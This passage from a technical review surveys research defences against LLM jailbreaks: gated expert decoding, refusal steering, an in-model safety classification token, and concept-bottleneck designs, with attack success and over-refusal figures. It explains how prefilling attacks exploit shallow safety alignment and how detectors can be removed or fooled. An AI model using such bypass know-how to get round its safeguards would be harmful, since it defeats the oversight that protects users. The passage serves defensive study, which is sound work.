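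$$I_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_b(y) - p_e(y)|$$

The result is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have no likely tokens in common. A single disagreement may mean little, so the system keeps a running total that leaks a little at each step:

$$v_t = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)v_{t-1} + I_t$$

When $v$ reaches a threshold, the gate opens for one token and $v$ resets. In a made-up example with $\tau = 2$ and a threshold of 1, a steady disagreement of 0.6 produces totals of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the gate opens at the third token. With a steady disagreement of 0.4, the total levels off at 0.8 and the gate stays closed. The name comes from the method's resemblance to a simple model of a nerve cell.

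While the gate is open, the system mixes the two sets of probabilities:

$$\tilde{p}(y) = p_b(y) + \alpha\left(p_e(y) - p_b(y)\right)$$

Before the reply begins, the main model scores the prompt from 0 to 10 for severity and three other aspects of risk. The system combines these scores to set $\alpha$. If the combined score is above 5, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the expert largely determines the token. Otherwise, $\alpha$ is 0.1. An operator can read the combined score before the answer appears, but the gate may open at any point in the reply.

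NGSD helped most with the models that were easiest to attack. For Vicuna, an older chat model, the attack success rate fell from 96% to 4% under the GCG attack and from 76% to 6% under PAIR. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 10% to 2% under PAIR and from 50% to 3.3% under one form of the prefilling attack. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, dropped from 81.5% to 78.8% with NGSD and to 68.7% with SafeDecoding, an earlier method that mixes in an expert without a gate like NGSD's.

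Shen and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that NGSD reduces unsafe output without increasing false refusals. On FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the share the models answered fell from 79.2% to 65.0% for Vicuna, from 22.0% to 16.5% for Llama and from 60.0% to 45.1% for Qwen3. One possible cause of the drop is that disagreement is only an indirect sign of danger, since a model with 1 billion parameters will also disagree with a larger one about arithmetic or word choice.

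They also compared the gate with a moving average of the disagreement. At a threshold of 1.0, GCG succeeded 96% of the time with the moving average and 4% with the neuron. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, whereas the neuron's running total can. At a threshold of 0.5, GCG failed against both gates, and the main difference was under PAIR, which succeeded 14% of the time with the moving average and 2% with the neuron.

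The expert and the main model must share a vocabulary, so each model family needs its own expert. A developer can train one small expert and use it with several larger models in the same family, whereas SafeSwitch needs new probes and a new head for every model.

### Where to read the signal

Most chat models are transformers, which are built around attention, but some newer designs instead carry a running memory from token to token. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested whether a detector and switch would work in these newer models too.

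Their detector is a linear probe that scores each prompt once. If the score passes the threshold, the system adds a fixed vector to the model's internal values throughout the reply:

$$y_t \leftarrow y_t + \alpha\,\hat{u}$$

Here $y_t$ is a layer's output at token $t$, and $\hat{u}$ points from the average internal value on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones. The probe's own direction separates harmful from harmless prompts well, but adding it instead of $\hat{u}$ did not control refusal.

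In all these models, each layer computes a new output and adds it to a total carried up from the layers below. Bosco and Srinivasan found that $\hat{u}$ worked reliably when they calculated it from the new output, but usually made the text incoherent when they calculated it from the total. Once they had a good vector, it mattered much less where they added it. In Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, the attack success rate was 6% whether they added the vector to the new output or to the total.

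The component that produces the new output differs between architectures, so a developer has to find where to read in each one. The table shows the results against the prefix injection attack.

| Type of model | Model | Where they read the direction | Attack success without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| State-space | Falcon-Mamba | block output | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Transformer | Mistral-7B | attention output | 98.0% | 14.0% |
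| Transformer | Llama-3.1-8B | attention output | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Recurrent | RWKV-6 | time-mix output | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Hybrid | Zamba2-7B | attention output | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Hybrid | Zamba2-7B | Mamba output | 31.7% | 5.0% |

The improvement in RWKV-6 is modest and was measured on only 40 prompts. Results also varied with the attack. With the gate, persona roleplay attacks on Falcon-Mamba still succeeded 30% of the time, down from 81.5% without it.

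Falcon-Mamba also has a signal that is readable but not overridable. This signal is the step size, which controls how much each token changes the running memory. A probe could detect harmful prompts from the step size very accurately, but forcing the step size to a constant left refusals unchanged. Joshi and colleagues warn about this possibility.

Bosco and Srinivasan also ran the gate without its detector, so that it acted on every prompt. Attacks on Falcon-Mamba still succeeded 5% of the time, but the model refused 86% of the safe prompts, compared with 12% with the detector, which was no more than the original model refused. The added vector produces the refusals, and the detector limits them to the right prompts. The 12% is favourable because the detector was trained on the same kind of safe prompt. On a harder set of harmless prompts, over-refusal with the gate was 46.3%.

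Bosco and Srinivasan also tested a much simpler system, in which the same detector triggers a fixed refusal message, and it did about as well. The defence was equally strong, and over-refusal on the harder set was 47.5%. They present the gate as evidence about how refusal works inside the model, and say that it adds no defensive strength. Steering is therefore worth the trouble only if it offers something that a filter can't, such as the explanations that SafeSwitch's refusal head gives.

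The choice of steering method affects how often attacks succeed. *BarrierSteer* (2026) tested one detector with several interventions on Gemma-2-9B. The attack success rate was 19.5% without any defence, 18.2% and 12.5% with two fixed interventions, and 0% with one that adapted its correction to the current hidden state.

### Can someone detach the detector?

Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to SafeSwitch's probe as to filters, and add that it "can be independently bypassed or removed". Bypassing and removal require different kinds of access, so they need separate answers.

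Anyone who controls the software that runs the model can remove the detector, which leaves the original model undamaged, as in the "never" rows of the SafeSwitch table. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes safety tools outside the model in general as trivial to disable for users who have the model itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point.

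Putting the safeguard in the weights makes it harder, but not impossible, to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people with the weights of an open model can also undo its safety fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues call for access controls on the Safe Transformer's safety bit for a similar reason. Users who can only send prompts to a company-hosted model can't remove a detector, whether it is attached or built in.

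Bypassing is the more serious problem for a hosted model because it needs no such access, only a prompt that the detector misjudges. Bosco and Srinivasan state that their defence is only as good as its detector. In RWKV-6, the DAN jailbreak reduced the share of harmful prompts that the detector caught from 100% to 0%. When they optimized an attack against the detector and gate together, the success rate on a transformer rose from 3.7% to 15.3%. But in a similar test on Falcon-Mamba, the detector caught all 100 prompts.

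Detectors can also fail without anyone targeting them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) compared existing detectors on different kinds of prompt and found that one raised false alarms on many mathematics questions, while another missed many harmful jailbreak prompts.

The evidence supports both parts of the objection, but it doesn't show that a built-in detector would be harder to fool. A classifier inside the network can also misclassify a prompt. Feng and colleagues compared the Safe Transformer with its base model and a fine-tuned version of that model, but did not test SafeSwitch on the same attacks.

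## A classification token trained into the model, May 2025

SafeSwitch's detector is separate from the chat model and doesn't change its weights. In May 2025, Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University instead trained a detector into the model, using one extra token that classifies text as benign or malicious. The model recomputes this classification as it writes, so the classification can change partway through a reply. They wanted this because of a known weakness in ordinary safety training.

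### Safety training mostly changes the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models they came from. They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety test set, and paired each with a harmful answer. At each position $k$ in the answer, they measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed:

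$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

A few opening words can make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help.

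The probability of a harmful reply $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\; \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can push the product to zero by reducing only the left-hand factor. The model then looks safe in normal use, but nothing restrains it once a reply has started differently. Prefilling attacks exploit this by starting the reply with harmful tokens. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, they succeeded 42.1% of the time with five such tokens and 57.0% of the time with 40.

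Standard training gives a model little practice at recovering once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. RLHF scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues supplied that practice by writing 256 "safety recovery examples", in which a reply could contain up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal, and mixing them with ordinary instructions. After this training, prefilling with 40 tokens succeeded 4.5% of the time instead of 57.0%. The GCG attack on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, succeeded 19.0% of the time instead of 65.6%. The model's MMLU score barely changed (46.3 to 46.6), and its AlpacaEval score fell from 51.8 to 49.5.

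They also found that later fine-tuning on harmful data changes the first few tokens most. When Llama was fine-tuned on such data with a loss that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the standard loss. Neither remedy gives the operator a variable to read or set.

### Is the safety signal diluted?

In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim trace the weakness to how models learn to refuse. They see refusal training as a yes-or-no classification task that the model has to work out implicitly. According to *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, an NC State news release about their related work, current models make this decision at the start of the reply. Li and Kim blame competing objectives, including tone, style and phrasing,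 for diluting the safety signal. They expect recovery examples to work when a reply switches from harm to refusal once, but to work less well when harmful content comes up several times or late in a reply.

As evidence, Li and Kim measured the entropy of two chat models' next-token probabilities over the first 100 tokens of each reply. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. It was higher with prefilling than for plain harmful requests, and higher still for harmful requests nested inside stories. They interpret this increase as hesitation.

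This only weakly supports dilution. Plain harmful requests get stock refusals, which are among the most predictable texts a chat model writes, while a story can continue in many ways whether or not it is harmful. So the entropy could rise without any conflict between safety and other objectives. But the design doesn't depend on the diagnosis, and readers can judge its results separately.

### How the token works

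Li and Kim put a classification token, or CLS token, at the beginning of every input, an idea they borrowed from BERT, a 2018 language model built for tasks such as classification. A small classification head takes the token's final hidden state and outputs the probability $p$ that the text is benign. They chose a separate token over the simpler option of putting the head on the last ordinary token because that token's hidden state is also used to predict the next word, and they worried that the two tasks would interfere with each other.

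In an ordinary chat model, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a token at the very beginning would have nothing to classify. Li and Kim therefore changed the attention rules for this one token:

| Stage | The CLS token attends to | Tokens that attend to the CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | all other tokens | none |
| Fine-tuning | the prompt | reply tokens only |
| Generation | the prompt or part of the reply | reply tokens |

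During pretraining, the model's predictions of ordinary text are the same as if the CLS token weren't there. During fine-tuning, reply tokens can use the CLS token's hidden state, so the classification can influence the reply directly. The CLS token must not attend to the reply at this stage, because information about later words in the reply could then leak into the predictions of those words.

Each stage adds a classification loss to the usual one:

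$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretraining}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ is the next-token loss on ordinary text and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}}$ is the same loss on example replies. With $c = 1$ for benign text and $c = 0$ for malicious text, the classification loss is the cross-entropy

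$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\left[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Li and Kim set $\lambda_1$ to 0.01 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 or 0.01, so that classification wouldn't crowd out the model's other abilities.

The researchers continued pretraining the base version of Llama2-7B on Wikipedia text, which Llama Guard had labelled as benign or harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on 29,600 examples, half of them malicious. The malicious prompts all came from ALERT, a safety dataset, and were paired with refusals that gave reasons. The benign prompts came from LIMA and Alpaca, two sets of ordinary instructions.

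The classifier has to classify replies in use, but under these rules fine-tuning never trains it on any. This ability seems to come mostly from learning to classify prompts rather than from the labelled Wikipedia text in the pretraining stage, because the attack success rate rose only slightly when Li and Kim skipped that stage.

### A reply that goes wrong partway through

Before the reply begins, the CLS token classifies the prompt. If $p$ is below 0.5, the system starts the reply with "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model completes the sentence. If the prompt looks benign, the model starts to answer, and the system updates the classification as the reply grows. For these updates, the CLS token attends only to the latest $r_2$ tokens of the reply, with $r_2 = 10$ in the main tests. After $\tau$ malicious classifications in a row, the system inserts the same refusal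 opening into the reply.

In a made-up example with $\tau = 3$ and a reading after every token, a user asks for a short story about a burglar:

1. The CLS token reads the prompt and gives $p = 0.9$. The model starts the story.
2. For the first 40 tokens, $p$ stays above 0.5.
3. The story begins to turn into real instructions for breaking into a house. After token 41, $p$ drops to 0.4. The system records this as the transition point, and the CLS token now attends to a window from ten tokens before it to ten tokens after it.
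4. After tokens 42 and 43, $p$ is 0.3 and then 0.2. That makes three malicious readings in a row, so the system inserts the refusal opening and the model explains why it is stopping.

If $p$ had climbed back to 0.7 after token 42, the system would have treated the low reading as a false alarm, perhaps set off by the word "crowbar", and the story would have continued. Waiting for three readings protects against false alarms less than it might seem to, because consecutive readings cover mostly the same words and are likely to be wrong in the same way.

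The inserted opening relies on a shortcut that Qi and colleagues found, in which a model that has begun to refuse usually continues to refuse. Li and Kim end the opening with "because" so that the model gives a reason, which they expect to make it less likely to switch to complying. They considered two simpler options. Stopping immediately with a fixed message would turn every false alarm into an unexplained refusal. Relying only on the reply tokens' attention to the CLS token would leave the operator with no definite point at which the system intervenes.

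This design rereads the reply, which is its main difference from most of the designs so far and from Feng and colleagues' Safe Transformer. The Safe Transformer sets its safety bit once per prompt and keeps it fixed for the whole reply. *ForeSight* (2026) offers some evidence on whether one early reading is enough. A classifier trained on the hidden state at the first generated token still worked at later positions without retraining. Its accuracy was fairly stable for Llama-3.1-8B but declined for Qwen3-8B. The classifier was also less accurate on the hidden state from just before the reply, so a verdict based only on the prompt misses some useful information.

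A model may not need a new token for this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that chat models resumed refusing when the system interrupted a harmful reply and reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The hidden states at that marker separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at the latest word of the reply, and the separation improved as the reply grew longer. Ordinary safety training had apparently given these models a signal that a detector could reread at any point. Li and Kim's training may do more to add a convenient place to read such a signal than to create the signal itself.

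### Comparison with SFT, DPO and RLHF

Li and Kim compared their Llama2-7B model with three others. The first was trained with SFT on the same data, and the second with the same SFT followed by DPO on additional preference data from ALERT. The third was Meta's released chat model, trained with RLHF on unpublished data. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Test | SFT | SFT + DPO | Released RLHF model | With CLS token |
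|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvBench, asked plainly | 1.15 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| HEx-PHI, asked plainly | 3.33 | 4.24 | 2.73 | 0.3 |
| AdvBench, prefilling | 92.7 | 12.12 | 39.62 | 0.4 |
| HEx-PHI, prefilling | 92.73 | 21.52 | 60.91 | 1.2 |
| HarmBench, GCG | 41.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| AdvBench, AutoDAN | 13.08 | 0.77 | 61.3 | 0.77 |
| AdvBench, DeepInception | 38.0 | 0 | 36.0 | 2.0 |
| AdvBench, decoding attack | 89 | 0 | 87 | 0 |

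The SFT column shows the shallow alignment problem. That model refused nearly every harmful request asked plainly but failed on more than nine in ten under prefilling. The model with the CLS token was fine-tuned on the same data and almost never failed.

DPO closes much of the gap. It matches the CLS model under AutoDAN and the decoding attack, and does slightly better under DeepInception, where the CLS model's 2% reflects a single failure. The CLS token's clearest advantages over DPO are under prefilling and GCG. The comparison with the released chat model is weaker evidence about RLHF as a method, because the training data also differ.

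Li and Kim also compared their model with the results that Qi and colleagues had published for recovery training:

| Test | Released chat model | With recovery examples | With CLS token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Decoding attack, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Decoding attack, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

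Against prefilling attacks, training on 256 synthetic examples worked nearly as well as the classifier, without an extra token or any checks during generation. The CLS model did better in every row, but the figures come from two research groups with different judging procedures, so a two-point gap means little. The gap on the HEx-PHI decoding attack is harder to attribute to those differences. GCG would have been the most useful comparison, since it still succeeded 18.4% to 19.0% of the time after recovery training, but Li and Kim didn't have the computing power to run it on the same two test sets.

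The method also worked on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had already been fine-tuned. With the CLS token, the model's attack success rate fell from 92.12% to 0.4% under prefilling on AdvBench and from 82% to 10% under DeepInception. The remaining failures include a reply that discussed mail fraud step by step. In another case, which combined DeepInception with prefilling, the model wrote a few harmless sentences of a story about a "super evil doctor" and then refused.

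Mistral's general abilities changed little. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, went from 7.56 to 7.38. Its GSM8K score went from 41.09 to 41.77, and its MMLU score from 59.1 to 58.2. The largest losses among the other tasks were about two points, on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, which test common sense and elementary science.

### Which parts matter, and what they cost

Li and Kim removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The attack success rate rose when they let the CLS token attend to the whole conversation instead of a short window, and also when they stopped inserting refusal openings. The CLS token's hidden state still had some effect without the inserted openings. In a test that began with a harmless question about cooking and turned violent at the tenth token, the reply changed when its tokens could attend to the CLS token, and changed more when Li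 and Kim increased the weight of that attention. This test intervened on the hidden state's influence, but it covered only one scenario.

The patience setting $\tau$ made a noticeable difference under DeepInception:

| Malicious readings needed in a row ($\tau$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average position at which the model stops | 1.1 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| Attack success (%) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

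Li and Kim say only that their experiments used values of $\tau$ up to 3. The 2% in the main comparison matches $\tau = 1$, where a single bad reading triggers a refusal. At $\tau = 3$, DeepInception succeeded 6% of the time.

A wider window also weakened the defense. With $r_2 = 20$, the attack succeeded 16% of the time, probably because older, harmless text outweighed the newest words. The threshold had the largest effect. $p$ stayed around 0.5 under DeepInception but was close to 0 for most harmful requests asked plainly. When Li and Kim counted a reading as malicious only if it was below 0.1, the attack succeeded 66% of the time and the model took an average of 221 tokens to stop. Raising $\tau$ or lowering the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore weakens protection and lets more harmful text appear before the refusal.

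Updating the classification after every token would take a lot of computation. Li and Kim tried four schedules: once at the start, every ten tokens, every token, and an "annealing" schedule that checks often at first, then less often, and eventually stops. Annealing was about as safe as checking at every token, and it added less than 0.2 tokens of processing for each token generated.

The design saves compute by leaving the end of the reply unchecked, which is a weakness because it is meant to catch harmful content that appears late. Most of the tests put the harmful material in the prompt or at the start of the reply, so they would hardly reveal this weakness. A provider who expects long replies might prefer periodic checks, even though they would use more compute over the whole reply.

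### How strong is the evidence?

ALERT supplied all the malicious training prompts, and four of the tests use altered versions of its requests. This overlap hardly matters for Llama2-7B, because even the SFT model failed on less than half a percent of those tests. But Mistral's failure rate on ALERT's prefix attack fell from 49.29% to 0.01%, which may partly reflect training on prompts from the same dataset. The prefilling and GCG results are better evidence because they use AdvBench, HEx-PHI and HarmBench, which were not training data.

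Llama Guard labelled the pretraining text and was also the first judge of the replies in most of the tests. GPT-4 reviewed only the replies that Llama Guard had flagged, so a harmful answer that Llama Guard missed counted as safe. A classifier that had learned to miss the same kinds of harmful text would therefore score better than it should. The effect is probably small, since the pretraining stage contributed little.

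A bigger gap is that neither the main results nor the project page includes an over-refusal rate. Li and Kim warn several times that a cautious setting will produce more false positives, but the tables for those settings list only attack success, delay and computation. Mistral's steady MT-Bench score rules out frequent refusals of ordinary requests, but it is weak evidence about requests like the Python question. SafeSwitch, for example, raised over-refusal while hardly changing scores on general knowledge. A model fine-tuned on equal numbers of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, with no harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, could easily learn to react to alarming words.

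The comparisons also combine two changes. The CLS model has an extra training objective and, unlike the SFT, DPO and RLHF models, a system that monitors each reply and can insert a refusal. To test whether the classifier needs to be inside the model, researchers would have to give the SFT model an external detector that checks on the same schedule and inserts the same refusal opening. If that did equally well, the benefit would come from checking the reply repeatedly, which a separate filter could do.

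None of the attacks in the comparison was designed to make the classifier output "benign". GCG, for example, searches for text that makes a chosen harmful reply more likely. Li and Kim argue that recomputing the CLS token disrupts this search, because the hidden state keeps changing while the attack text stays fixed. An attacker who also optimized against the classifier would pose a different problem, as Bosco and Srinivasan found when they attacked their own detector on a transformer.

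### Nobody set the label by hand

Li and Kim tested their system only in automatic mode. An operator could presumably force a refusal by setting the label to "malicious", because the system would then insert the refusal opening and the model would usually continue from it.

Forcing an answer looks much harder. Setting the label to "benign" would stop the system from inserting refusals, but the fine-tuned model would still produce its own. In Li and Kim's closest test, which left the CLS token out of the input, attacks with plainly worded requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI succeeded 1.15% and 3.03% of the time, about the same as for the SFT model. They present this as a minimum level of safety that remains if the token is missing. For an operator trying to override a mistaken refusal, it suggests that most refusals would remain. However, the test used only harmful requests, which many operators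 would want the model to refuse, and there is no corresponding result for harmless ones.

An operator would have to replace the CLS token's hidden state as well as the label to fully override the classification. The classification head computes the label from that hidden state, but reply tokens attend to the hidden state, not the label. If the operator changed only the label, the reply would still draw on a hidden state that had produced the opposite label.

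Even then, the model might not follow the classification. In the fine-tuning data, every malicious prompt comes with a refusal and every benign prompt with an answer, so the classification and the prompt always agree. The model can learn when to refuse from either one, and the loss doesn't train it to rely on the classification when the two conflict.

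## Bottlenecks and latent codes inside language models, 2024 to 2025

In Li and Kim's model, the reply depends on a hidden state rather than on the label an operator can read. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem by making the output depend on the named values themselves. The idea comes from image classification, and in 2024 and 2025 researchers adapted it and some related designs to language models.

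### A layer that the output depends on

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays in two steps. One network, $g$, takes the x-ray $x$ and predicts ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. A second network, $f$, sees only those ten values and predicts the grade:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

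The layer that holds $\hat{c}$ is the bottleneck. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can correct that value and get a new grade. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten predictions with the true values reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Without corrections, the bottleneck model's error on x-rays was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard model. On a task with 200 bird species, the bottleneck raised the share of wrong answers from 17.5% to 19.9%.

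Koh and colleagues contrast this with a model that predicts the features and the grade separately from the same hidden state, so changing a feature has no effect on the grade. Correcting the features can also fail in a true bottleneck if they get too little weight in training. In that case, replacing the predicted values with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, because $f$ had learned to rely on values that no longer matched the named features.

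### Leakage

A bottleneck leaks when the output depends on information that isn't part of what the named values mean. This information can be encoded in the named values or bypass them.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an example of hidden information in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to answer two questions about images of handwritten digits: is it a four, and is it a five? The images included no fours or fives, so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The probabilities reflected how closely each image resembled a four or a five, which was a clue to what digit it was.

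Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

where $C$ is the true label, $\hat{C}$ is the model's value for it, $Y$ is the outcome, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the digit example, the right-hand side is zero.

Training encourages models to store extra information in the named values. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), doing so usually lowers the loss while the values remain accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the standard loss requires each value to reveal its concept but doesn't limit what else the value holds.

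A leaking refusal score would be hard to interpret. An operator might read both 0.02 and 0.08 as "harmless", while later layers used the difference to distinguish a cooking question from a chemistry question. Rounding the score to a single bit removes most of its capacity to carry such extra information, but a bit that doesn't always match its label can still carry some in its errors. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) likewise reports that leakage is weaker with binary values but still occurs.

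A chat model cannot avoid the other route, a path around the named values, because no short list of concepts can convey everything a user has asked. The model needs a second input $\psi(x)$ for the rest, so the output becomes $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$. Koh and colleagues warn that this prevents clean interventions, since the second path may also carry information about the concept the operator is changing. Suppose an operator sets a refusal variable to "answer" for the Python question. If $\psi(x)$ still marks the request as dangerous, the model may refuse anyway, and the log will show "answer" next to a refusal.

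Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. A leaky model can still respond properly to interventions if its training also minimises the error that remains when someone sets all the concepts by hand. For an override, responding properly to interventions is a more practical standard than having no leakage, because the operator needs the reply to follow the variable regardless of what other information the model has about the prompt.

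### Concept Bottleneck LLMs

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (December 2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built CB-LLM, which sends the last hidden state of Llama-3 8B into two parallel layers. One has a neuron for each named concept, and the other has unnamed neurons for everything else. A final linear layer combines their outputs to score every token in the vocabulary.

With only this structure, the final layer could take what it needs from the unnamed neurons and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons. At the same time, they trained the unnamed layer to make the classifier's guesses uninformative, by minimising

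$$\mathcal{L}_e = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept $k$. This sum is lowest when all concepts look equally likely. The classifier is needed only during training.

They tested the model on four collections of text, using each collection's categories as the concepts. For detection, they checked whether the right neuron was the most active. For steering, they set one neuron to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check the text's category. The chance column assumes that every category is equally likely. All figures are percentages.

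| Collection | Chance | Detection, no adversarial training | Detection, with it | Steering, no adversarial training | Steering, with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST2 (2 categories) | 50 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 57 | 82 |
| Yelp (2) | 50 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 69 | 95 |
| AGNews (4) | 25 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 52 | 85 |
| DBpedia (14) | 7 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 21 | 76 |

Adversarial training hardly affected detection but greatly improved steering. On DBpedia, the version trained without it identified the category 99.3% of the time, but only 21% of the text it generated matched the category the researchers had set. A developer who measured only detection would have missed the difference in steering.

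Steering made the text somewhat less fluent. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for another language model to predict. On Yelp, it was 13.0 for CB-LLM and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model, though on DBpedia CB-LLM did slightly better. They consider such differences small because the perplexity of broken text can reach about 500.

A linear classifier can miss information stored nonlinearly. This matters less in CB-LLM because only one linear layer follows the unnamed neurons. If a developer put the same bottleneck halfway up the network, the layers above could recover information that the classifier missed.

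### A chatbot with four named neurons

Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four named neurons. Two indicate whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. The chatbot detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies followed the researchers' settings 91.37% of the time.

Reading and overriding therefore use different neurons. The "harmful request" neuron describes the prompt, and an operator who wants to change the reply has to set one of the other two. The original judgment stays on record after an override, but the operator can't tell from it alone what the chatbot will do.

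The 91.37% is a single score, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot failed more often on the benign setting or the toxic one. Also, a benign reply isn't necessarily a refusal. The detection figure comes from test data of the same kind as the training data, and in the published example the neuron reacts strongly to words such as "kill", so the Python question would be a harder test.

The two paths can also be separated without adversarial training. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a similar model for protein sequences, with 718 concepts. They added a penalty when the named and unnamed parts pointed in similar directions, which they say "encourages, but does not guarantee" separation.

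They also compared the bottleneck model with models that receive the concepts as tags in the input, like CTRL's control codes. They argue that a model can ignore a tag but has to use a concept layer inside it. Setting a concept changed the intended property about three times as much in the bottleneck model as in the alternatives. Part of the advantage over the plain tag model arose because they chose which positions to edit in the bottleneck model but edited random positions in the tag model. Choosing the positions roughly doubled the effect by itself.

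Steerling-8B, described in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, later applied the idea to general text. Its hidden state affects the output only through known concepts and a larger number of unknown ones. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports suppressing harmful concepts or copying in the concept pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that". The attack success rate fell from 80% to 29%, a large drop for a base model with no safety training. Guide Labs gives no over-refusal rate, and copying a whole pattern of concepts is less transparent than setting one variable named "refuse".

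### LatentGuard

CB-LLM's concept layer comes after the last hidden state. Shu, Li and Li (2025), in *LatentGuard*, worked further down in the network, with a variational autoencoder (VAE). An autoencoder has two parts: an encoder that turns data into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent, and a decoder that rebuilds the data from $z$. In a VAE, the encoder produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number, and the system draws $z$ at random:

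$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. Training penalises poor reconstructions. It also penalises latents that stray far from a fixed distribution, called the prior, which limits how much information $z$ can carry about the data.

The latent in an ordinary VAE has no labels, so nobody knows in advance what each number will come to represent. Shu and colleagues added labels. LatentGuard has three stages:

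1. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on refusals and answers that begin with reasoning about whether to help.
2. They trained a VAE on values from the middle and upper layers. The latent has 52 supervised numbers: 30 for the topic of the prompt, 21 for the type of attack and one that indicates whether the prompt is benign. Another 2,000 numbers have no labels and hold whatever else the decoder needs.
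3. When the model is in use, the system encodes the hidden values, changes chosen supervised numbers, decodes the result and puts it back into the model.

The loss in the second stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error, the second measures the error on the 52 labels, and the third measures the distance from the prior.

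Shu and colleagues raised the numbers for attacks and lowered the benign indicator for harmful prompts, and did the reverse for harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. PAP, DRA and adaptive attacks are three kinds of jailbreak.

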